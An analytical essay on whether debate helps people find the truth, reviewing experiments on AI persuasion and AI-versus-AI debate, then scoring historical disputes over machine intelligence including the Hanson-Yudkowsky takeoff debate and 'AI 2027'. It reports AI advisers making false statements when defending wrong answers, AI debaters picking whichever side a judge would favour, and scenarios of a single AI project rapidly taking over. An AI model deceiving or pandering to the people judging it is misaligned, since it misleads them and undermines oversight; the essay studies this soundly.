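The human advisers in these experiments had no special skill. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI against much stronger opponents in 18,978 written conversations. They recruited 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, paid them to research the subjects beforehand, and let them choose the policies they expected to argue for best. Members of the public rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a debater or an AI.

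The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated subject did. The AI systems raised it by another 4.6 points. Then 43 of the debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and could look up what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coaching didn't improve their results by more than chance could explain, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children.

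Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI won because it could supply far more information. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write at about human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. This is good evidence that quantity matters, although the restriction changed speed and length together and may have made the AI's arguments worse in other ways. There is also some reason for caution about this explanation because, after coaching, the debaters made about 54% more checkable claims per conversation but weren't clearly more persuasive.

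Since these were policy questions with no correct answers to check against, the study can't show whether the AI moved people towards the truth. More information could be a good reason to change one's mind. But *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study by several of the same researchers, found that the methods that made AI systems more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A listener impressed by the number of facts on one side may be responding to the same thing that made those facts less accurate.

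### Two speakers who disagree

In the first experiments with two-sided debate, in 2022, one or two rounds of argument didn't help judges answer questions about a text they hadn't read in full. Longer debates worked better. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had AI systems debate questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who answered without a debate.

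These questions were nearly ideal for debate because the answer was in the story, the debaters could quote it, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. An honest debater could often win by quoting the right passage.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose a harder subject, factual claims about COVID-19. Half of their 68 judges held mainstream views and half held sceptical ones. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks. In some sessions, two copies of the AI model GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question them. In others, a single copy argued for an answer picked at random.

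The share of right answers rose from 63% to 70% after the debates and went from 61% to 60% after one-sided advice. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both sceptics and mainstream judges. With one-sided advice, sceptics improved from 59% to 64%, while mainstream judges fell from 63% to 56% because they were easier to mislead. When a wrong adviser contradicted a judge's right answer, mainstream judges switched to the wrong one about 60% of the time and sceptics 39%. Perhaps people who already distrusted official accounts were also more suspicious of the AI, but the experiment didn't test this.

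The judges were overconfident after both kinds of session, though less so after debates. Their Brier score was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after one-sided advice. Ada, who says 50% every time, would have scored 0.25. So judges who heard one adviser did worse than someone who had no opinion, and judges who heard both sides did only slightly better than her. (Rahman and colleagues also tried claims about the climate, but only with AI judges.)

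Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about scientific subjects that most know little about. A typical question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which it did, or only paid for research into them and then lost interest. Of the 92 people who read a debate between two AI systems, 41% were right beforehand and 58% afterwards. Another 80 people questioned a single AI adviser. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, but their accuracy went from 51% to 49%.

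Luck explains little of the improvement. A group that starts below 50% on a two-choice question can improve just by guessing again, since each guess has an even chance of being right. But 54 judges started out wrong and 38 started out right, so random switching would have moved about 1.4 judges to the right answer for each one who left it. Instead, 19 moved to the right answer and 4 left it.

The comparison with one-sided advice is weaker. The two groups started at different levels of accuracy, and with so few people, chance could explain the difference in their final accuracy. Rahman and colleagues have better evidence for this comparison, because their groups started with nearly equal accuracy and they ran 448 sessions of each kind.

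### What an opponent changes

Accuracy before and after a debate depends partly on how much the judges already knew, so the designs are easier to compare by counting only the people who switched answers. This table's figures for debates are calculated from the published totals. In the COVID-19 debates, for example, judges started with the wrong answer in 165 sessions and switched to the right one in 74 of those. They started with the right answer in 283 sessions and switched to the wrong one in 43 of those.

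| Who argued | Won over by the right side | Won over by the wrong side | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI adviser (Jones and colleagues) | 81% | 71% | 1.1 |
| One human adviser (Jones and colleagues) | 65% | 33% | 2.0 |
| One AI adviser (Rahman and colleagues) | 75% | 51% | 1.5 |
| Two AI debaters (Rahman and colleagues) | 45% | 15% | 3.0 |
| Two AI debaters (Carro and colleagues) | 35% | 11% | 3.3 |

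The COVID-19 experiment gives the cleanest comparison because it used the same AI model and the same claims in both designs. With an opponent, the right side won over 45% of the people who disagreed with it, down from 75% without one. The wrong side's rate fell further, from 51% to 15%. Debate seems to work mainly by protecting people who are already right. It is less good at correcting people who are wrong, most of whom kept their original answer after the debates.

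The table also shows that a truth advantage doesn't guarantee better judgments. In the COVID-19 experiment, a single adviser was 24 points more persuasive when it was right, but the people it contradicted became less accurate overall because more of them had started with a right answer than a wrong one. Advisers corrected 62 wrong answers and made 71 right ones wrong.

Suppose that a share *a* of an audience starts out right. Argument wins over a share *t* of those who are wrong and misleads a share *f* of those who are right. The audience becomes more accurate only if

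$$(1-a)\,t > a f, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad a < \frac{t}{t+f}$$

The limit is about 60% with the single adviser's rates, *t* = 0.75 and *f* = 0.51, and 75% with the debaters' rates. If these rates stayed the same for every question, a debate about something that 90% of people already get right would leave the audience less accurate. The rates would probably vary, since people usually have better reasons for beliefs that are easy to get right. Still, the result is a reason not to judge debates only by how many mistaken people they convert.

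### Why the designs disagree

One reason for the difference is that a listener on her own can't spot the false statements that would expose a bad adviser. Jones and colleagues used an AI model to check their transcripts and found false statements in 94% of conversations when the AI adviser defended a wrong answer and 7% when it defended a right one. A conversation was thus more than 13 times as likely to contain a false statement when the adviser was wrong, so anyone who could reliably spot false statements would have had strong evidence for telling wrong advisers from right ones. The participants heard the same statements and did little better than chance. An opponent who knows the subject can point out the false statements, as Irving and colleagues hoped.

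The effect of skill fits this explanation. Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate when both debaters were made more persuasive. Jones and colleagues found that with a single adviser, greater skill weakened the advantage of being right, and they found the same tendency when they compared AI advisers with human ones. A skilled liar is harder to catch when unopposed, but an equally skilled opponent can use the same skill to expose the lie.

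The speakers in all of these debates were evenly matched, because the researchers put the same AI model on both sides. People arguing in public may be less evenly matched. If one side can produce five times as much information as the other, as the AI did against the champion debaters, the audience may get something closer to one-sided advice than to a debate.

The judge also needs to lack something that the debaters can supply. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that when the debaters had no private information, debate often did no better than asking the judge directly. Carro and colleagues' results with AI judges are consistent with this. Those judges had probably learned many of the facts in training, so most started with far more right answers than the humans did. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance,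 and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the debaters know more than the judge, but not so much more that she can't evaluate their arguments. Their results fit this, but they didn't deliberately vary the gap in knowledge, and humans differ from AI judges in many other ways.

Results also differ between the experiments with a single adviser. The AI's truth advantage was 10 points for Jones and colleagues and 24 for Rahman and colleagues. In Rahman's experiment, the advisers argued about COVID-19 and had to cite real sources, and listeners could compare the claims with their own memories of the pandemic. Jones's physics and probability questions often have a wrong answer that feels right, so intuition may have helped the wrong side. Either difference could explain the gap, and nobody has tested them separately.

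### Order, audience and discussion

Speaking second can help a debater whether or not they are right. In *AI Debaters Are More Persuasive When Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), several members of Carro's team had AI systems debate questions with no agreed answer. When the debaters took turns, the judge favoured the second speaker, who had seen the other's argument before replying. The later experiment with human judges avoided this by having both debaters write at the same time.

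In the 2025 study, the AI debaters could also choose a side after learning what kind of judge they would face. They tended to pick the position the judge would favour, even when they had earlier preferred the other. A human speaker who wants to win can likewise adopt a position the audience already half believes, and an observer who sees only the result may attribute the win to the strength of the argument.

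Discussion among the judges didn't help either. Carro and colleagues had some of their human judges talk to each other for three to ten minutes after reading the debate. Accuracy was 63% before they talked and 62% afterwards, while confidence rose from 66 to 71. Unlike people solving the four-card puzzle, these judges couldn't demonstrate the answer to one another, because none of them knew more about supersonic aircraft than the debaters had told them.

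Pooling the judges' votes without discussion worked better. The researchers sorted judges who had read the same debate into groups of three and took the majority answer, which was right 63% of the time after the debate, compared with 43% before it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the accuracy after the debate to 65%. Judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more after hearing both sides were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all the judges in that analysis.

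### When nobody has the answer

Debates about the future of AI lack several things that helped the right side in these experiments.

Decisive facts matter most. Someone defending the right answer about masks or supersonic flights can cite a study or a law, and the opponent has to deny it or invent something. In a dispute about what will happen in 2040, both speakers can keep to statements that are true today, so counting false statements would do very little to help a judge decide who is right.

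In the experiments, advisers with the wrong answer hardly ever relied only on statements that were misleading but true. Jones and colleagues found misleading statements without false ones in only 51 of 3,563 conversations. This was fortunate for the listeners, because the people who coded the transcripts agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other category. Honest people who are wrong about the future will mostly mislead in this way, by giving true facts too much weight or leaving others out. An opponent can mention the omitted facts but can't prove how much weight the rest deserve.

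Listeners also need a firm basis for judging the arguments. The AI's truth advantage was close to zero among people who were only half sure of their answer, and a sensible outsider should probably be about that unsure about AI in 2040. If she is more confident, nobody can tell her whether she is like the people who were confident and right or those who were confident and wrong.

The protection an opponent provides seems more likely to carry over to disputes about AI, at least for claims about present systems that people can already check. The results for one-sided advice suggest that someone who hears only one side will become more confident but no better informed. An outsider therefore has good reason to find the best reply to any argument about AI before changing her mind, but much less reason to think that the side she prefers after reading both is right about AI in 2040.

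### An experiment with forecasts

Researchers could use forecasting questions to measure how much of the truth advantage remains when the answer lies in the future. Jones and colleagues cite one study of AI persuasion that used such questions, so the method is practical. A fuller experiment would compare both designs.

A study to test this would start with several hundred yes-or-no questions about technology, each with a date and a written rule for resolving it. One question might be whether any AI system will reach a certain score on a named test, with a named harness, by the end of next June. For each question, a coin flip would decide which of two equally capable debaters argues for yes. They would write at the same time so that neither gets the last word.

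Judges would give a probability before and after reading one of four things, chosen at random: the case for yes, the case for no, both cases, or a neutral summary of the same facts. Once the questions resolved, the researchers would compare the judges' Brier scores. The neutral summary matters because debate might help people only by informing them, in which case judges who read the summary should improve as much as those who read both cases.

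The number of questions in the experiment would matter more than the number of judges. Everyone who judges the same question shares its outcome, so a thousand judges could all be right about one question by luck. If the side that turns out to be right wins 60% of debates, the researchers would need about 200 unrelated questions for an 80% chance of distinguishing this from a coin toss. If the true figure were 55%, they would need nearly 800.

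Even excellent debates would look less accurate on these questions than on questions about masks, because the future is uncertain. Suppose the side with the better evidence wins 80% of debates. On a question with a known answer, that side is right, so the likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. If the outcome with better evidence behind it happens only 75% of the time, the side that turns out to be right wins 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 65% of debates, and the ratio falls to 0.65 / 0.35, or about 1.9.

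The researchers could ask proven forecasters the same questions to separate bad debates from plain uncertainty. If the forecasters predict well and the judges don't, the debates failed to bring out evidence that existed. If the forecasters also do no better than chance, there may have been little evidence to bring out.

The questions should also resolve at different times, some after a month and others after six months or two years. It would support the view that open argument favours the truth if judges improved about as much on the two-year questions as on the one-month ones. If the improvement shrank steadily as the time to resolution grew, and had nearly vanished at two years, it would be hard to justify relying on who wins an argument about 2040.

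## Who turned out right in earlier disputes over machine intelligence

An experiment with two-year forecasts has to wait two years for results, but many predictions from older disputes over machine intelligence can already be checked. Four of these disputes left good enough records to compare who seemed to be winning with who turned out right. In each case, the answer depends a good deal on the year of the comparison.

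### Dreyfus and the chess program

In 1957, Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would discover and prove an important mathematical theorem. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, thought this was nonsense. In "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", a paper he wrote for the RAND Corporation in 1965, he argued that researchers working on games, translation and problem-solving kept having quick success with simple cases and then getting stuck. He compared their claims of progress to those of a man who climbs a tree and says he is on his way to the moon.

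Dreyfus thought early AI research got stuck because people don't think by following rules. A good chess player notices that one part of the board looks promising and starts there, rather than working through thousands of moves. Someone who hears an ambiguous word usually knows which meaning the speaker intended without considering the others. He thought these abilities came from having a body, needs and a familiar world, and that nobody could write them down as instructions.

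AI researchers were scornful. Seymour Papert, also at MIT, replied to Dreyfus in 1968 with a memo subtitled "A Budget of Fallacies". Dreyfus had also written that chess programs still couldn't play at an amateur level, and that a ten-year-old had beaten one. In 1967 he lost to Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT. A newsletter for AI researchers reported with some glee that the machine could beat Dreyfus.

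Dreyfus's loss to a chess program in 1967 was a great rhetorical success for his critics but very poor evidence on the main dispute, whether AI was on its way to human intelligence. He had described the programs of 1965, not set a limit on all future ones. A program that could beat a weak player was likely by 1967 if AI was on that path, and also likely if AI was having another of the early successes that Dreyfus said led nowhere, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1.

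By the late 1980s, Dreyfus's criticisms looked much stronger, because rule-following programs had run into trouble with everyday knowledge, roughly where he had said they would. In his 1993 history of AI, Daniel Crevier called some of these criticisms accurate and perceptive, and suggested that researchers might have acted on them earlier if Dreyfus had been less aggressive. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, fulfilling Simon's chess prediction thirty years late. Deep Blue won by searching enormous numbers of positions, which Dreyfus had said people don't do.

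Learning systems have since damaged one of his main claims and supported another. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he put translation and riddles among the tasks that digital computers could not master. Language models now handle both, on digital computers and without bodies. But nobody wrote their abilities down as rules. The models learned from examples, using neural networks, and Dreyfus and his brother Stuart had defended neural networks in 1988 as an alternative to programming with rules. (Even then, he expected a network to need a humanlike body and humanlike needs before it could generalise as people do.)

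Dreyfus can fairly claim to have known that hand-written rules would not be enough, but his opponents can claim that he was wrong about what computers could do. An outsider would have heard in 1967 that Dreyfus had lost and in 1990 that he had been right all along.

### Lighthill and the general-purpose robot

Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, had more influence over funding than Dreyfus, who controlled no budgets. Britain's Science Research Council asked Lighthill to survey AI research before it decided what to fund. In his 1973 report, he approved of practical automation and of using computers to study the brain. But he thought that robots and general problem-solving programs, which researchers hoped would connect the two, had not delivered what their builders promised.

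His main technical argument was the *combinatorial explosion*. If a program has ten options at every step, a five-step plan has 100,000 possible versions, and a twenty-step plan has 10²⁰. A method that works on a toy problem may therefore never finish a real one.

The BBC filmed a debate on Lighthill's report at the Royal Institution in London, in which he called the general-purpose robot a mirage. His opponents were Donald Michie, who ran a robot project in Edinburgh, John McCarthy of Stanford, and the psychologist Richard Gregory. McCarthy argued that AI was a science in its own right, whether or not it connected automation to the study of the brain. He also pointed out that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the start.

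The research council cut its support for AI research, and serious work continued at only a few British universities. Lighthill won, judged by the policy that followed. But the historian Jon Agar (2020) found in the records that the council had given Lighthill a preliminary steer on his supposedly independent report. If officials already leaned towards cuts, their decision is weaker evidence that his arguments were convincing, and even weaker evidence that he was right.

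On robots, he was right for a long time. Factories bought specialised machines, while the general-purpose robot stayed in the laboratory for decades. A bet from the same period also suggests that his opponents were too optimistic. In 1968 the chess player David Levy bet McCarthy, Michie and others that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. Levy won the bet in 1978, and a computer finally beat him in 1989.

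Lighthill's argument looks worse now as a judgment on the whole approach. Programs beat the best human players at chess in 1997 and at Go in 2016, although the number of possible games was as large as ever. They used faster computers and better ways to ignore unpromising moves. When the report came out, Geoffrey Hinton was a doctoral student in Edinburgh, working on neural networks inspired by the brain. He later left for the United States, partly because he couldn't find funding in Britain. Such networks eventually became the basis of systems that can translate, write programs and control robots, so studying the brain did turn out to be connected to automation.

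Lighthill's report may have helped make its own predictions come true, since British researchers who lost their funding could hardly build a general-purpose robot. American researchers had more money and didn't build one either, though the comparison isn't perfect because their funders also became stricter in the 1970s. Lighthill can claim that the promised results were not close, but Michie and McCarthy can claim that the field was worth funding anyway. By 1983 the British government agreed with them and, under pressure from Japanese competition, resumed funding AI research.

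### Hanson and Yudkowsky on a sudden takeoff

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about the future of AI on their shared blog in 2008 and debated live in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, a transcript and later essays in more than 700 pages. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares the debate's status among people who care about the subject to that of the Lincoln-Douglas debates.

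Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that it would matter enormously. They disagreed about *FOOM*, a fast takeoff by a single AI project within weeks or less. According to a summary in the book, Hanson thought there was less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, while Yudkowsky thought the chance was more than 10%.

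Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that plans to keep using its tools to build better ones, in secret, until it can take over most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an audience. But the team never came close to taking over anything, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, most of which come from a large community of builders and users.

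He also looked at the three times growth had suddenly become much faster, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. The gains had spread more widely each time because people had become better at copying each other. He expected the gains from AI to spread more widely still.

Yudkowsky thought AI was different because it would improve its own ability to make improvements. Engelbart's tools helped his team but didn't improve anyone's brain. A human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and Yudkowsky thought most of the difference in ability came from better mental algorithms. If so, a small team in a basement might find a few deep insights and build an AI good enough to find the next ones itself. Hanson replied that humans surpassed chimpanzees mainly because language let them accumulate culture, which no individual brain could have invented.

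Near the end of the 2011 debate, Hanson compared intelligence to the quality of New York City, which comes from thousands of little things. Yudkowsky said intelligence was more like a car, a machine with a particular design that does a particular job.

The live debate took place at the trading firm Jane Street. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than first movers did in the farming and industrial revolutions. Yudkowsky argued for the motion and Hanson argued against it. Before the debate, 45 people voted for it and 40 against. Afterwards, 32 voted for it and 33 against. The moderator gave the win to Hanson and called the count "highly unscientific".

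A reader commenting on *hanson debating yudkowsky jun 2011* pointed out that the vote total fell by 20 while the margin moved by only six. The totals would be the same if 13 supporters and 7 opponents had stopped voting and nobody had switched sides. If those 20 people had dropped out at random, about 11 of them would have been supporters, so a split of 13 to 7 could easily be due to chance. Hanson wrote that his win "probably says little about me", since contrarians usually win such debates.

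Another reader found Hanson much more effective because Hanson summarised Yudkowsky's arguments before answering them. But this reader had been less sympathetic to Yudkowsky to begin with, and said he couldn't tell whether Hanson's advantage was an illusion. A vote for or against also doesn't fully capture a disagreement over probabilities. For example, Hanson told the audience that Yudkowsky might be right and that somebody should be working on the problem.

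### Scoring the debate

In 2023, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn checked whose predictions in the book had held up and published the results as *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. Neither man had given probabilities for most of his predictions, so 1a3orn asked whether someone who believed Yudkowsky or someone who believed Hanson would have been more surprised by what happened. This amounts to estimating a likelihood ratio by feel. Five predictions seemed fairly easy to judge.

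Yudkowsky clearly won on *Cyc*, a huge database of facts about the world that people had entered by hand. Hanson admired it and expected serious AI projects to import its knowledge. Yudkowsky suggested replacing all the English names in Cyc with random symbols and seeing what the program could still do. Not much, he thought, because it knew almost nothing about the real world. Modern AI systems have had no need of Cyc. (Dreyfus had also expected it to fail, for related reasons.)

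1a3orn also gave Yudkowsky a small point on *brain emulation*, which means scanning a human brain in enough detail to run it on a computer. Hanson thought emulation slightly more likely than AI written by programmers to come first, and later wrote a book about a society of emulated people. AI has advanced rapidly since then and emulation hasn't. The point was small because both men had said they were very unsure about timing.

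Hanson turned out to be right about whether AI systems could share what they learned. Yudkowsky concluded in 2008 from the variety of AI designs that it would be very hard for one system to use what another had learned. He thought even two AIs with the same design might form such different concepts that their thoughts were effectively in different languages. Hanson answered that most technologies start out in many forms and then converge, which makes sharing easier. AI developers did converge, first on neural networks and then largely on one design, the transformer. They now routinely take networks that others have trained and adapt them to new tasks.

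Hanson was right that AI projects would benefit from each other's improvements. A better transformer helps with speech, images and text, and companies routinely copy each other's methods. Yudkowsky had expected an improvement to one project to be of little use to others.

1a3orn also ruled for Hanson in the fifth dispute, on *computing power against algorithms*, and thought this ruling should count for a little more than the one on Cyc. Yudkowsky expected progress to come mostly from better algorithms. He guessed that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a 2008 desktop computer, or maybe even a 1996 one. Hanson wrote that most successes in AI came when hardware became cheap enough to use old methods more vigorously. According to 1a3orn, the computing power researchers used for training doubled every six months from 2012 to 2020. That is 16 doublings, or a factor of about 65,000,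 and the increase was nearly always essential to the better results.

Other predictions were harder to judge. Hanson thought that an AI would need the knowledge humanity had accumulated, while Yudkowsky thought that a good enough design could skip most of it. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero became the strongest Go player in the world without studying a single human game, and Yudkowsky claimed this as evidence for his view. Hanson called it very weak evidence, since he had always allowed that narrow tools could do such things. A few years later, the most general AI systems were the ones that had read a large part of everything people had written. 1a3orn thought this favoured Hanson if language models turn out to matter more than game-playing programs. (1a3orn also cited AI systems for the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2 as needing human data, but OpenAI's Dota system learned mainly by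 playing against itself.)

Yudkowsky has also said that he argued in the debate for simple designs that work well across many subjects, and that GPT-3 went further in his direction than he had expected. 1a3orn searched the book for the argument about car design that Yudkowsky remembered making, and couldn't find it. Yudkowsky had said that an AI with human-level abilities would be general, and that it might take only about ten insights to get there, but neither is quite a prediction that its design would be simple.

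1a3orn concluded from a small sample that Hanson had done a little better, but that someone who gave Cyc a lot of weight could call it a draw.

### Objections to the scoring

Yudkowsky, by contrast, said in 2021 that events had turned out closer to his view than to Hanson's. In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, Jotto999 (2022) objected to this remark, among others, complaining that Yudkowsky implied he had a great record without having made predictions anyone could score.

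Some readers would have judged Yudkowsky right about shared content. Developers usually train each new language model from scratch instead of building on a competitor's, and combining what two finished models know is still hard unless they began as the same model. This is a fair objection to the claim that machines can easily trade thoughts, but it is weaker against Hanson's broader expectation that what one project learns will help others, because a developer can train a new model on an older model's answers.

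Others thought Yudkowsky deserved more credit on computing power. Modern systems take a vast amount of it to train but far less to run, and some language models run on a laptop. Nobody knows what people could have built on 2008 hardware with today's algorithms. But a weak model on a 2020s laptop falls far short of a human-level mind on a 2008 desktop, and anyone who had planned around Yudkowsky's estimate would have badly underestimated how much hardware the leading projects would buy.

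Who turned out right depends as much on which predictions are chosen as on how each one is judged. In a comment on Jotto999's post, Zack Davis quoted Hanson as expecting machines to be able to use Cyc well before they could use ordinary human writing. Language models proved that wrong. Hanson had also called it "pure fantasy" to create human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical design. That claim hasn't been proved wrong yet, but the idea he dismissed looks much more plausible than it did.

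The score between Hanson and Yudkowsky depends on how the predictions are counted, even when everyone agrees on the facts. Counting one point for each of 1a3orn's five predictions puts Hanson ahead 3 to 2. But two of Hanson's points, both about sharing, depend on the same expectation that AI designs would converge, and merging them makes the score 2 to 2. Adding Davis's example then puts Yudkowsky ahead 3 to 2, unless it counts as part of the point about Cyc, which leaves them tied.

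Paul Christiano, the gradualist who later conceded the Olympiad bet to Yudkowsky, gave a more mixed assessment in a comment on Jotto999's post. He thought Yudkowsky had clearly won against Hanson on how soon AI would become important. Hanson had asked researchers how far their fields had come towards human ability in the previous twenty years, and used their answers to forecast that AI would take roughly 300 years to get there. Melanie Mitchell, one of the debaters in Toronto, had told him that work on reasoning by analogy had come 5% of the way, which implies 400 years in total at a steady pace. In 2022 Christiano gave an OpenAI model ten puzzles of the kind she had worked on, and it got nine right.

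But Christiano didn't think Yudkowsky had the upper hand overall, because the debate was about whether a small group could suddenly take over the world. AI projects had become billion-dollar affairs, and he thought the idea of nine people doing it looked even crazier than it had in 2008. Oliver Habryka disagreed. He thought OpenAI had only about 30 people when it released GPT-2 and perhaps 60 when it released GPT-3, and said that small software teams often beat enormous ones. Ten months later, Davis counted about 290 names on GPT-4's contributor list. Habryka agreed that this was evidence against him and said he had become less confident in small teams over the past year.

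That exchange was more productive than most of the debate it was about, because Habryka's claim was specific enough for a list of names to count as evidence against it.

### The claim that nobody has settled

The predictions scored so far were all side predictions. The absence of a fast local takeoff to date favors Hanson, but only very slightly, because neither man gave a date. Suppose Yudkowsky had put the chance of a takeoff at exactly 10% and Hanson at 1%, and both had thought a quarter of that chance fell before the end of 2026. Yudkowsky would then have given a probability of 97.5% to no takeoff by then and Hanson 99.75%, a likelihood ratio of 1.02 in Hanson's favor.

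More informative questions are whether AI systems have begun to improve AI, and who benefits when they do. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to decide which work counted. The same month, OpenAI announced in "Research acceleration" that it had an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the research priorities.

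In an independent test, "Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?" (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

Yudkowsky can fairly say that AI is starting to do what he expected, and that most people would not call a jump from less than 1% to 26% in six months gradual. He can also say that the real takeoff begins only when people are no longer the bottleneck. But Hanson's objection was to the idea that one project would keep the benefits to itself, and he never denied that AI would help to build better AI. Two rival companies announced similar progress within the same month, after spending billions of dollars on hardware, and both sell their models to customers who use them to build their own things. As Christiano put it in 2022, a team that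 becomes three times as productive by using an AI coding tool is more like Hanson's story than Yudkowsky's, especially if everyone can buy the tool.

The size of the leading company's advantage would be better evidence than anything in the 2023 scoring. If AI does a growing share of the research and competitors still catch up within a few months, that supports Hanson's view. If one company's lead starts to grow and its rivals can't close the gap by copying or hiring, that supports Yudkowsky's. Even this evidence may come too late to be useful. Habryka argued that an AI could become dangerous without first making its owner rich, since destroying things can be much easier than building them, so economic measures might show nothing unusual beforehand.

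### "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

In April 2025, two groups published long, very different accounts of the next few years. "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues, is a month-by-month scenario in which an AI company automates its own research. By March 2027 the company has a system that writes software better than the best human engineers, and by the end of the year it has superintelligence. In "AI as Normal Technology", the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI would change the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners could buy electric motors long before they learned to redesign their factories around them.

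Kokotajlo had joined the argument about track records in a comment under Jotto999's post. He said he thought his forecasts about advanced AI were better than the typical ones on the forecasting site Metaculus, but that he didn't have much of a track record. "AI 2027" made enough dated predictions to give him one.

Informed opinion moved back and forth between "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology" during 2025. Wiblin (2026), in an episode recorded that January, described how forecasts of imminent transformative AI spread through the AI world in early 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models. In the second half of the year, expected timelines became even longer than they had been before those models appeared. Someone who judged the dispute by prevailing opinion would have favoured the first account in the spring and the second by Christmas, although no important prediction in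 either had resolved.

The AI Futures Project, which published "AI 2027", graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 in early 2026. It found that the quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. "AI 2027" predicted that AI agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software tasks, by the middle of 2025, but the best scored about 75% that summer. The group also estimated how much AI speeds up AI research, which nobody can observe directly. That estimate was far below schedule, mostly because the group had revised its view of how large the speed-up was at the scenario's start, rather than because progress had been slow.

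In the scenario, the superhuman programmer arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would take about 35 months and arrive in March 2028. If the 65% pace holds, that one-year error is small compared with the disagreement between the two accounts. The pace probably won't hold exactly, because the scenario depends on progress accelerating.

Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead published the "Q1 2026 Timelines Update" in April 2026. In it, Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because the length of the tasks AI systems can complete seemed to be doubling about every four months. His forecast moved earlier within about three months of Wiblin saying that everyone's were moving later. He deserves credit for publishing the changes, but they also show how much a verdict on who was right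 can depend on whether it is made in January or April.

Narayanan and Kapoor can cite data from companies to support their view. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, in "Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future" (August 2026), reported that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that rate, the share would take nearly five more years to reach 50%. McKinsey's "The state of AI in 2026" found that 40% of companies with revenue above a billion dollars were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies that saw any effect of AI on their operating profit stayed at 37%.

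There is also some evidence for the bottlenecks they described. According to MIT Sloan's "AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?" (September 2026), research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%, evidently because writing code was not the only thing holding up new software.

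These figures support "AI as Normal Technology" less than they seem to. In November 2025, members of both teams agreed in a joint article that AI would be a normal technology until much stronger systems arrived, and that very strong systems would not be normal if companies built and deployed them soon. Both sides therefore expected ordinary firms to be slow to adopt AI in 2026. If Narayanan and Kapoor's view made figures like these 95% likely and Kokotajlo's made them 80% likely, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.2.

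The two views differ more about what happens inside the AI companies, where people can start using a new system the day they build it. "AI 2027" deserves credit for predicting early that coding agents would become central there and that companies would use them to speed up their own research, but not for the pace it predicted. Its most dramatic predictions are about 2027. "AI as Normal Technology" deserves credit for predicting AI's slow spread through the rest of the economy. Its main prediction is about decades, so it will take even longer to find out whether it was right than whether Hanson was.

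### Why four cases can't give a rate

In all four disputes, both the apparent winner and the ruling on who was right changed, so an honest scorer counting how often the apparent winner was right could get almost any total. That count is therefore a poor measure of the truth advantage for arguments about AI.

Even with a clear verdict in each dispute, four cases are too few to estimate well how often the winner of an argument is right. If the winner had been right in two of the four, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 7% to 93%. That interval also assumes the cases are independent, which they aren't. Dreyfus and Lighthill attacked much of the same research, and "AI 2027" revived Yudkowsky's side of the argument with Hanson in a new form.

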